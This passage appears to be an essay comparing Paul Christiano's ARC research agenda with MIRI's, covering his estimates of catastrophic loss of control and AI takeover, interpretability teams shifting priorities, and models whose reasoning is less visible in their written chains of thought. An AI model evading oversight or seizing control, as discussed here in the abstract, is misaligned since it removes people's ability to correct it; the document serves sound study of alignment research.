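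These are one researcher's guesses about his own project, but they are unusually modest. Christiano presents ARC as a backup in case existing methods break down, which he thinks has a 20–30% chance of happening. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the following year and 15% over three years. Two months later he told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year looked more like 10% than 1%.

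The second bet has become less popular. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tries to work out what happens inside networks, announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses (Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks fully. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less. That makes tools for looking inside models more urgent, which is a reason to prefer partial tools that work soon. The two teams' decisions are some evidence that full explanations are far off, but weaker evidence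 against ARC's bet, because both teams were looking for explanations that people could read.

### How far this brings Christiano towards MIRI

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016. He adds that it is also worth spending "a bit of effort" on fundamentally new methods, and he offers ARC as a promising one. His remark about 2016 is therefore less of a concession to MIRI than it sounds when read alone.

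ARC's own project is closer to MIRI's in one respect, because its estimator has to give sensible odds on mathematical facts that it has not had time to work out. This problem is logical uncertainty, one of the four topics that Christiano doubted in 2018 would make the key difficulties much easier. ARC is working on it because a specific plan needs it, which is how Christiano had said philosophical questions should arise. MIRI can reply that it identified the right question years before anyone had a use for it. Both claims are reasonable. ARC can also compare its odds with the results of sampling to see how far off they are, a check that MIRI's earlier project lacked.

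The two research programs still differ over who should do the understanding. MIRI wanted people to stop being confused about intelligence, so that they could design a system they had reason to trust. ARC expects an explanation to be about as large as the network, and perhaps just as incomprehensible to a person. A computer program would read it and produce a number. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, someone asked what this would mean for a chess program. ARC answered that the explanation should make it possible to estimate the program's chance of winning from any position with less computation than playing games would take, and to find positions where the program fails, but it would not teach anyone the rules of chess.

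Someone using such an estimator could know that a model was dangerous without knowing what its goals were. That might be enough for Christiano, because training needs only a number to reduce, whether or not anyone understands it. For MIRI, it would leave the original confusion in place, and people would have to trust the estimator for reasons that depend on what "mechanistic" and "structure" mean. ARC has not managed to define either word, so its researchers must do some deconfusion of their own before anyone could rely on the results.
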